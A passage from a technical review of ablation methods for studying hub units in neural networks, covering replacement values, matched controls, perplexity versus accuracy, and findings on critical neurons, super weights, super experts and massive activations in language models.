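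The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the older measures when suitable pairs of inputs exist. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Zeroing could therefore misidentify which components matter, as well as overstate how much components matter.

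These components are much larger than single units, and the task is narrow, so the percentages may not hold for hubs. Optimal ablation fits each constant to the task. When an experiment removes hundreds of units, fitting their constants together amounts to a little retraining, which could hide some of the network's reliance on those units. The constants also have to be fitted again for each set of units. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain the inner workings of models, includes optimal ablation and fits the constants for up to 1,000 steps, starting from the mean.

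### When the new value misleads

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison, covering single units in a much larger model. The researchers looked for hidden units in feed-forward blocks that specialise in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the top 0.1% of units, ranked by how much a unit's activation differed between two versions of a problem, multiplied by the gradient. They then ablated those units while the model did a different task.

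Their main experiment used counterfactual values from a version of the problem with a different answer. On one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated it with means and zeros. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, with the drop on tasks in other domains in brackets:

| Domain of the ablated units | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
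| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

All three methods did more damage within a domain than across domains, but how much damage they did depended on the replacement value. Within domains, counterfactual values did roughly three to eight times as much damage as means. Zeroing did more damage than mean ablation for language and physical reasoning and less for the other two domains. The most damaged domain was formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation, and language under zeroing.

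Han and colleagues explain the large counterfactual effect by calling the new value "actively misleading". Suppose a later layer picks a plural verb whenever the unit that is 8.5 for plural subjects and 7.5 for singular ones is above 8.0. Counterfactual ablation swaps the two values, so the model gets every verb wrong. With zeroing, the model always picks the singular and is right half the time. With resampling, it is also right half the time, by chance. Scoring 0% rather than 50% doesn't mean the unit carried more information. The ranking probably also favours the counterfactual method, because the ranking estimates the effect of that same replacement.

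### When zeros and means agree

Several recent studies rely on zeroing and use means as a check. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the five attention heads most important for maths word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. The score dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Switching off five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed groups of components and single units in five models and reached the same conclusions when they switched to means.

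Agreement between zeroing and mean ablation is informative only if the mean differs from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on tests of grammar. Across these tests, the drops in performance from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. According to the paper, the mean was a single number averaged over all units in all layers. In the five families with near-perfect agreement, that number was within about 0.0001 of zero, so mean ablation was in effect the same as zeroing. A mean over all units is also no substitute for each unit's own average, because a unit that averages 8.0 and another that averages −8.0 would cancel out.

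Neither zeroing nor mean replacement gives reliably steadier results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, found that zeroing was harsher and that some of its results varied more. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studied models that score other models' answers, found more variation with means and used zeroing for that reason.

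### Positions, layers and weights

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation in a transformer, including the replacement value, the size of the parts, the token positions and the set of parts removed. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different combinations.

An experimenter can replace a unit's activation at every token or at only one. Replacing it only at the last token leaves the unit's effect on earlier tokens intact, and attention can carry that effect forward to the last token. Replacing it at every token removes the unit from the whole computation, which suits a test that measures perplexity, since perplexity scores the prediction at every token. Zhang and Nanda faced a related problem in choosing which words to corrupt. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary"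 revealed all three with almost every technique.

The number of layers at which a unit is zeroed matters most for coordinates of the residual stream. Zeroing a coordinate after one layer erases what earlier layers wrote there, but later layers can write to it again, so keeping it at zero requires zeroing it after every layer. The effect of intervening on several layers together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each block alone, respectively.

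Finally, experimenters can switch off a unit by changing its weights instead of its activation. Setting all of its outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as zeroing its activation. Setting its incoming weights to zero leaves the bias in place, so the unit outputs f(bₖ) on every input. If f is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, a unit with a bias of 2 always outputs 2, and a unit with a bias of −1 always outputs 0. A study that describes either operation as "removing the unit" should specify what happened to the bias.

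Researchers must also choose a replacement value when they damage weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared replacing weights with zeros and with three kinds of mean, using a standard measure of how far the model's predictions moved. When the replacement was the mean of the whole matrix, which was close to zero, the result typically differed from zeroing by a factor of about 1.02. The factor was about 1.17 for row means and about 1.55 for column means.

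### A rule for independence from the replacement

A finding that hubs matter more than other units can be treated as independent of the replacement value if it holds under zeroing, mean ablation (using each unit's own mean) and resampling from ordinary text. In each case, the gap between the hubs and the comparison units should be larger than the variation between repeats. If the hubs' means are close to zero, zeroing and mean ablation count as one method. Optimal ablation is a stricter check where fitting the replacement values is practical, because it removes most of the harm caused by the replacement value itself.

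The rule applies to comparisons, not to effect sizes, which one should always report with the replacement method. For instance, Han and colleagues' three replacements support the claim that damage is greater within a domain than across domains, but not any claim about which domain is damaged most. If hubs stand out only when their activations are set to zero, the experiment shows that the network needs their usual level of activity, but not how important the information they carry is. Zheng and colleagues used only zeros in their main hub removals, so those results do not yet satisfy the rule.

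## Setting controls and measuring the damage

Removing almost any part of a network makes it somewhat worse, so a drop in performance after removing hubs means little unless it is compared with the drop after removing other units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the researchers took the 1% of units most closely linked to a point of grammar and set them to a mean value. Performance fell by 7.88% on average, but it also fell by 5.82% when they did the same to random units, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on which units they chose.

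A single random set isn't enough, because the damage varies between sets. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports five trials that each removed six random layers from a small language model. The removal that included the first layer raised perplexity to 204,370, while those that left it in averaged about 350. If only one of the five included the first layer, the mean was about 41,000, far from every individual result. A control therefore needs many random draws, and percentiles describe them better than a mean.

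With many control sets, one can estimate how often a control would do as much damage as the hubs:

p = (1 + number of control sets at least as damaging as the hubs) / (1 + number of control sets)

The 1s are added to count the hub set itself as one of the possible draws. With 20 control sets, p cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 5%, however badly removing the hubs damages the network. With 200, it can be as low as 0.5%.

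### Matching the comparison set

Hubs differ from a random selection of units in several ways besides being well connected. Each kind of matching removes one rival explanation:

| What the comparison set shares with the hubs | Rival explanation it removes |
| --- | --- |
| Number of units | Losing that many units anywhere would do the same damage |
| Layer | The hubs are in a layer where any loss is serious |
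| Number of connections | Losing that many connections anywhere would do the same damage |
| Activation size | Replacing large activations disrupts later layers, whether or not the units are well connected |
| Size of the change from normal | Pushing any units that far from their usual values would do the same damage |

Most studies match controls only by the number of units and the layer. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, did this when looking for hidden units that help Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, choose a word of the right grammatical category. They scored the units with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient at several steps between zero and the unit's actual activation. In the earlier example of a loss that varies as (a − 5)², this sum recovers the rise of 25 that a single gradient does not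 show. They kept the units that often scored highly and whose high scores were unevenly spread across the categories, which left 5,228 of 458,752 units, or 1.1%.

They then disabled all of these units and counted how often the model's next word changed category, using 200 unfinished sentences for each category:

| Category of next word | Key units disabled | Random units disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
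| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

A change of category was probably an error, because the researchers had kept only sentences whose original text and ten completions by another model all fell into the same category. Each layer had as many random units as key units, so neither the number removed nor the choice of layers can explain the gap, but activation size could. Integrated gradients multiplies a unit's activation by its average gradient, so it tends to select active units, while a random 1% will include many that are nearly silent. Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not state what value replaced the activations or how many random sets they drew. Their experiment is good evidence that their method finds hot-spots, but they did not rank units by connections.

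To match for activation size, the experimenter finds the average absolute activation of each hub, lists the other units in the layer whose average is within, say, 10% of the hub's, and picks one at random. Doing this for every hub gives one control set, and repeating it gives more. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies a similar control to features, which are patterns of activation that a second network learns to pick out from the first. Removing features that respond to a single token did more damage than removing random features of similar activation size. This was true even among the quarter of features with the smallest activations, although the difference was clearer among those with the largest. Activation size therefore could not account for the whole effect in that study.

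*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead matches the size of the change. The researchers changed the activations of units associated with a particular language, then shifted random units in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts did about 1% as much damage. This is strong evidence that the choice of units mattered, but two standard deviations is a small absolute change for a unit that varies little, so the two sets may still have differed in how much they altered the input to later layers.

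Sometimes the removed units have no matching units to serve as a control. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for units that were among the most active on four very different prompts and called them keystone neurons. Removing 90 of them from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy to zero on all four tests. There may be no other units active enough to compare them with. Ji and colleagues used other controls, including random units of the same type, much larger random sets and units with large weights, and none reproduced the collapse. Each unit in the study is one row or column of a weight matrix, so units with large weights are hubs by one definition. Removing them did far less harm than removing the keystone neurons.

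### Removing the same number of connections

Hubs have more connections than other units, so removing ten hubs removes more connections than removing ten random units. To control for this, one can delete the same number of connections at random and leave all the units in place. If this does as much damage as removing the hubs, it makes no difference that the hubs' lost connections belonged to a few units. In a fully connected layer, where every unit has the same number of connections, one could instead zero random weights until their absolute values add up to the total for the hubs' weights.

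In *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026) simulated 1,000 neurons that communicate by brief pulses, called spikes, with most of the synapses (the connections between neurons) arranged in a scale-free pattern. They removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the highest total degree, together with all their synapses. To control for the number of neurons and synapses lost, they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random from one copy of the network and the same number of synapses at random from another.

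They first measured how the whole network responded when they stimulated 20 neurons for 25 milliseconds. They also measured coherence, meaning how strongly the network's spontaneous firing concentrated on a single rhythm, at the noise level that gave the highest value:

| Network | Peak firing rate after stimulus | Peak coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | about 50 Hz | about 20 |
| Random neurons removed | slightly below intact | about 17 |
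| Random synapses removed | about 38 Hz | about 13 |
| Hubs removed | about 10 Hz | about 11 |

Removing the hubs also delayed the peak response from 50 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus began. Jagdev and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons or synapses removed cannot alone explain the damage. The stimulus response supports this well, since removing the hubs reduced the peak by 40 Hz and removing as many synapses at random reduced it by only 12 Hz. The evidence from coherence is much weaker. Random synapse removal accounted for about 7 points of the 9-point fall, and the researchers report no significance test for the ablations, so we can't tell whether the remaining difference is more than chance. They also did not match for firing rate, and hubs may simply have been more active than other neurons.

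An older experiment gave the opposite result. In *On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack*, Rodrigues, Barbosa and Costa (2005) used a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron has the value +1 or −1 and represents one element of a stored pattern. To test recall, the researchers corrupted 10% of a pattern, let the network update itself 50 times, and measured how closely the result matched the original. They summarised performance as the number of patterns a network could store before this match fell to 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

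Removing the highest-degree neurons first hurt a scale-free network more than removing neurons at random, and more than it hurt a randomly wired network with the same average degree. However, these comparisons did not equalise the number of connections lost. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore removed up to 300 hubs from a scale-free network and deleted as many connections at random from an identical copy as the first network had lost. Random deletion reduced recall more than removing the hubs did.

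Their explanation is that removing a hub mainly affects the one element it represents, while random deletion weakens recall across the whole pattern. The rules of the simulation probably added to this effect. A neuron whose input is exactly zero keeps its previous value, so a disconnected hub keeps its starting value, which is correct about nine times in ten. Most removed hubs therefore still counted as correct.

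Both experiments removed hubs from scale-free networks. Jagdev and colleagues measured activity spreading through the whole network, which hubs are well placed to carry, while Rodrigues and colleagues scored each neuron separately, so a hub counted no more than any other neuron. How much hubs matter therefore depends on the task and the measure as well as the wiring. Neither result would have been clear without a control for the number of connections.

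### Perplexity and accuracy

Increases in perplexity are easiest to compare as ratios, because the logarithm of the ratio is the rise in average log loss. An increase from 10 to 20 and one from 100 to 200 both add about 0.69 to the loss. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports both ratios and differences. It also uses paired tests on 100 examples, comparing the effect of switching off the chosen units with that of switching off matched random units on the same example. Pairing keeps differences in difficulty between texts from hiding the effect.

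However, perplexity can give a very different picture from accuracy on a task, as the results of Ji and colleagues show for two models. Perplexity here is for C4, a collection of web text, and MATH500 is a set of competition-style maths problems:

| Model and measure | Intact | Keystone neurons off | Random units off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, perplexity | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 82.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
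| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 94.2% | 0% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, perplexity | 69.2 | 521 | 501 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MMLU | 47.7% | 0% | 45.8% |

Switching off the keystone neurons raises Qwen3-8B's perplexity only slightly, and raises the DeepSeek model's hardly more than switching off random units does. Yet accuracy collapses in both models, probably because the accuracy tasks require the model to write a whole answer, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token when given the correct preceding text, so mistakes don't carry forward.

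The MMLU scores of zero are below chance, so, as with the zeros in Liu and colleagues' results, the damaged models had probably stopped answering in the one-line format that the prompts specify. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the four options would show whether it still ranks the correct one highest. The choice of task also matters for the control, since removing random units from Qwen3-8B lowered its score by 30 points on MATH500 but not on MMLU.

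For multiple-choice tests, it helps to express accuracy relative to guessing:

share of ability kept = (accuracy after − guessing rate) / (accuracy before − guessing rate)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 62% on a test with four options, the model keeps (62 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 67%, of its advantage over guessing. After the same fall on a test with two options, it keeps only (62 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 40%.

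### Divergence from the original output

Accuracy does not register a change in the model's probabilities unless its answer changes. A more sensitive measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's probabilities p and the damaged model's probabilities q, summed over every possible next token v:

D = Σᵥ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If ablation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02, but the model's first choice stays the same, so accuracy does not change. If ablation changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.34 and the first choice switches.

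Divergence needs no correct answers, so one can compute it on any text. But it measures change, which is not always harm. If the second token in the example was the right one, the larger divergence came from correcting a mistake. Divergence also shows little about what kind of change occurred. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the lesions ranked in much the same order by divergence whether weights were replaced with row or column means or with zeros, but the style of the generated text varied more with means.

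### Results by class and by task

An average over many classes can hide severe damage to a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed this for image classifiers in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They switched off one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. Each unit was a filter that detects the same pattern at every position in the image, so switching it off removed a whole grid of activations.

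One unit in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responded mainly to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone made at least one class lose over 10% of its accuracy, but no single removal reduced overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

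Picking the worst-affected class out of 365 exaggerates the damage, because some classes will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions (fixed mixtures of all the units in a layer) and picked the worst-affected class in the same way. Removing single units still did more damage to the worst class. Single units can therefore be important to a particular class even though, as Morcos and colleagues had found earlier, units selective for one class matter little to overall accuracy.

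Zhou and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each unit with the sum of the absolute values of its learned weights, which is close to the summed-weight definition of a hub. Removing units with larger sums tended to do more damage, both overall and to the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicated its importance, and that some units mattered for most classes, others for a few, and some for none. Both studies support a link between hubs and hot-spots in image classifiers. However, larger incoming weights tend to produce larger activations, so controlling for activation size could weaken the link considerably.

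Results for language models need the same kind of breakdown, by task or type of text. Removing ten hubs might destroy a model's ability to do arithmetic but leave average perplexity almost unchanged, if few of the test passages contain arithmetic.

### An example of a test record

The following record is invented, but it shows how the controls change the conclusion:

| Item | Record |
| --- | --- |
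| Units removed | The ten hidden units with the highest absolute degree in one layer |
| Replacement | Each unit's own mean |
| Test | 2,000 questions with four options each |
| Accuracy, intact | 80% |
| Accuracy, hubs removed | 62% (a drop of 18 points) |
| 200 random sets of ten from the same layer | Mean drop 1 point; 95th percentile 3 points |
| 200 sets of ten matched for layer and activation size | Mean drop 15 points; 95th percentile 19 points |

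None of the random sets did as much damage as the hubs, so p is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The hubs are clearly more important than ten units picked at random, but they don't stand out from equally active units. Switching off a matched set causes an average drop of 15 points, and the hubs' 18-point drop is below the 95th percentile for matched sets. If 16 of the 200 matched sets cause a drop of at least 18 points, p is 17/201, or about 8%.

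The result therefore leaves open whether connectivity matters. The hubs' high activations could explain the damage, but the extra 3 points might be a real effect of connectivity that is too small to stand out from the variation between matched sets. Drawing more matched sets would give a more precise estimate of that variation but would not reduce it. Repeating the test in other layers and in separately trained models would be more useful, because a small extra drop that recurs almost every time is unlikely to be chance.

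### What to report

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) argues that a reading of a model's units counts as a measurement only if the researcher reports which population of inputs it covers, how much the result varies across new samples from that population, and what checks show that the result comes from the model and not from the inputs or the arithmetic. For comparisons between stages of training, the researcher must also report the smallest change the comparison can detect. The same standard suits hub ablation, where the choice of text affects both the ranking of the units and the measured damage. Researchers can rank the units on two separate samples of text, report how far the two lists of hubs overlap, and measure the damage on a third sample.

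For someone else to repeat the test, the report needs to give:

- the exact model, what counts as a unit, and the layers and token positions affected
- the formula for connectedness, the text used for the ranking, and the list of units removed
- the replacement value and the sample it came from
- how the experimenter chose the control sets, how closely they match the hubs, and how many there were
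- the test questions or passages, the prompt format, the scoring rule and the guessing rate
- the intact score, the score without the hubs, the full spread of control results, and the results for each class or task

The report should also list every ranking, layer and measure the experimenter tried. Even if hubs were no different from other units, each comparison would have a 5% chance of showing hub damage above the 95th percentile of its controls. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is about 64%.

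## Reading a collapse after a few units are removed

In some language models, zeroing three or four units turns every answer into a string of backslashes. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units has almost no effect, so there is little doubt that these units are hot-spots. The reason for such large damage is less certain, but the best explanation so far is that the units produce a few enormous, nearly constant activations that later layers depend on, not that they hold a lot of information.

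### Searching for the smallest fatal set

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 openly available language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of units whose removal ruins the output. They call these units critical neurons.

They began by ranking units by their sensitivity to noise. They took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, converted it into the vectors x that the model receives as input, and made 100 copies with random noise added. A unit's score is the average change in its activation:

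Iₛ = average over the 100 copies of |aₛ(x) − aₛ(x + 5ε)|

Here ε is a new draw of noise for each copy, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Next, they zeroed the highest-scoring unit, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped once perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its original value. This took between 3 and 45 units, depending on the model. They then measured the damage on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Six of the 21 models show the range:

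| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ times |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 | 713,000 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 | 89,000 times |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 2,200 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 | 21 times |
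| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 14 times |

The paper's abstract links a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a model with 72 billion parameters. That rise actually occurred in Gemma-7B, which is about a tenth of the size. Perplexity in the 72-billion-parameter model rose by about 3.3 orders of magnitude. (Another table in the paper gives that model's original perplexity as 6.48, which would make the rise about 3.5 orders.)

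Even a perplexity increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude is a collapse, and the difference between 3 and 20 orders of magnitude means less than it seems to. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is about 256,000 for Gemma. A perplexity far above this means that the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Further increases mean that it is more confident in its wrong predictions, not that it has lost more ability.

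Qin and colleagues define a neuron only as the unit with index i at layer l, and the appendix adds no detail. Most of the critical neurons belong to the down-projections of the first and last few layers. Each critical neuron is most likely one output of a down-projection, the same kind of unit that Liu and colleagues masked.

The paper does not explain its total of 1.1 billion neurons for the 72-billion-parameter model. All the weight matrices in that model's 80 layers together produce about 7 million outputs per token. Three units out of 7 million is still a tiny fraction, so the main result does not depend on the total.

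Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding after losing their critical neurons. Some of these tests were scored leniently. On the coding test, for example, an answer passed if it contained anything recognisable as code, even if the code didn't work. A zero on that test means the model no longer wrote recognisable code, so it does not indicate that the removed neurons held coding knowledge.

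### Four units that matter only together

Qin and colleagues also zeroed every possible subset of the four critical neurons in two small models. The table gives the highest perplexity for each size of subset:

| Units zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | at most 18.5 | at most 13.7 |
| Any two | at most 19.7 | at most 14.2 |
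| Any three | at most 24.9 | at most 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the effects on log loss simply added up, removing all four from the smaller model would raise perplexity to about 19.6. The actual figure is about 80,000 times higher. An experimenter who removed units one at a time would have seen perplexity rise by 3% at most and concluded that none of the four mattered much. (Shapley values could reveal such a group.)

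The four units therefore appear to back each other up by doing much the same job. Any one of them is nearly enough to keep the smaller model working when the other three are removed. Qin and colleagues suggest that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on input from the others. The subset results fit that explanation less well, because if each unit could not work without the others, removing one should disable the rest and do serious damage.

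In the larger models, the researchers removed units only in order of rank, so the sets they found cause a collapse but may not be the smallest that do. The count can also depend on the threshold. In Gemma-7B, removing the same three units meets any threshold from about a sixfold rise in perplexity to a rise of 20 orders of magnitude. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, removing 45 units raises perplexity tenfold, but removing more than 1,000 does not raise it a hundredfold. That model may be more robust, or the noise score may have missed the units that matter most in it. The count alone isn't enough to tell which, because a poor ranking makes any model seem robust.

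The critical neurons hardly depend on the text used to find them. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the researchers repeated the search with 16 short texts in five languages and found the same three units each time. Further training did not remove the weakness. Removing the seven units found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also caused a collapse in two related models, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B.

### Super weights

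An even smaller change can cause a collapse. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. They call such a parameter a super weight. As a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. Perplexity rose to only 6.08, and accuracy fell to 69.2%.

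A weight in a down-projection connects one hidden unit to one coordinate of the residual stream. At token t, the block adds the following to coordinate j:

yⱼ(t) = Σₖ Wⱼₖaₖ(t)

If hidden unit k is extremely active at token t and its weight Wⱼₖ is large, one product dominates the sum, and yⱼ(t) ≈ Wⱼₖaₖ(t). To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues run one text through the model and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a huge spike. The input spike's position gives k, and the output spike's position gives j. They remove that weight and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined have three super weights or fewer, but Phi-3-mini has six.

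Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment with published coordinates in five models. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four options each:

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
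| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights instead, which had no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy. They conclude that the super-weight phenomenon does not apply to all language models. However, they changed both the models and the method of choosing weights, so the result could equally mean that the largest weights are the wrong ones to remove. Qin and colleagues collapsed three of these five models by zeroing between 4 and 11 units (for two of the three, they used a version with further training). This shows that those models have weak points that choosing weights by size missed, though it doesn't prove that zeroing a single weight could cause a collapse.

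Both studies are evidence against using large weights alone to find hot-spots. A unit can rank high by summed weights because it has many large weights that make no difference, while the one weight that matters barely affects the total. A super weight is distinguished by the combination of a large weight and an extreme activation, and measuring the activation requires running the model.

The OLMo-7B result also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, yet the model kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on ARC-Easy. Subramanian and colleagues scored that test by choosing whichever of the four answers had the lowest perplexity, so only the order of the answers counted. A 4,400-fold rise in perplexity adds about 8.4 to the average log loss. If the correct answer starts at 2.0 and the others at 2.6, 2.9 and 3.1, adding 8.4 to all four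 leaves the correct answer lowest, and the model still gets the question right even though it could no longer write a sentence.

### Super experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a handful of experts produce far larger outputs than the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, the top three are in successive early layers, and their largest output values were 744, 540 and 430. The fourth expert's largest value was 63.5.

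Removing all such experts from a model did serious damage, while removing the same number at random did almost none:

| Model | Experts removed | Average task score | Average after random removal | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 70.4 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 67.8 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 75.5 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

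An expert contains a whole block of hidden units, so removing one is a much larger change than removing a single unit or weight. The random controls show that the size of the change alone does not explain the damage.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern to OLMo-7B. Its scores fell almost to zero, while its perplexity rose by just over half. Its tests included competition mathematics and programming, which require long written answers in which early errors carry forward. The other two models took mostly multiple-choice tests, so the different scores in the table do not show that DeepSeek-R1 relies more on its super experts than the others.

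### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extreme outputs in these studies are commonly called massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few activations in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly the same whatever the text.

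Later layers might depend on the removed units because of how the model rescales vectors. Before each attention layer, it divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Suppose a vector has 2,048 coordinates, one with the value 1,000 and the rest about 1. The root mean square is about 22, so rescaling turns 1,000 into about 45 and shrinks the other coordinates to about 0.05. The large coordinate dominates the result, so the attention heads receive almost the same vector from this token in every text.

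A head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and the shares have to add up to 1 even if none of the tokens is relevant. In practice, most of the attention then goes to the token with the massive activation, which is known as an attention sink. Because that token's vector is nearly constant, the head adds nearly the same amount to the residual stream each time, which Sun and colleagues describe as an implicit bias term. Without the massive activation, attention would spread to other tokens, and heads throughout the network would copy material from them when they would normally contribute a constant. An early error of this kind would affect nearly every later layer, which could explain why such a small change ruins the output.

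Some of the evidence for this account comes from changing the replacement value. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), zeroing the massive activations severely damages a model, but replacing them with their means does no significant harm. The network depends on the large value being present, even though the value carries little information about the text.

However, the mean has to come from the same token position. If a unit has the value 1,000 at the first of 500 tokens and zero at the others, its average is 2. Ordinary mean ablation would set it to 2 everywhere and remove the massive activation almost as completely as zeroing. A collapse under both zero and mean ablation therefore doesn't prove that a unit carries information. Resampling from the same position in another text is a better test because it would leave a massive activation nearly unchanged.

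Qin and colleagues did not try means, but they did multiply the activations of the critical neurons by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

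They used this experiment to confirm that zeroing does the most damage, but it is also strong evidence about the cause. Multiplying an activation by 0.3 or by −1 keeps all of its information. Yet a factor of 0.3 raised the first model's perplexity about 400-fold, while reversing the sign did far less harm than zeroing. What the network seems to need most from these units is a large value, and even one with the wrong sign is much better than none. (For the hubs that He and colleagues studied in vision–language models, reversing the sign did more damage than substituting random numbers.)

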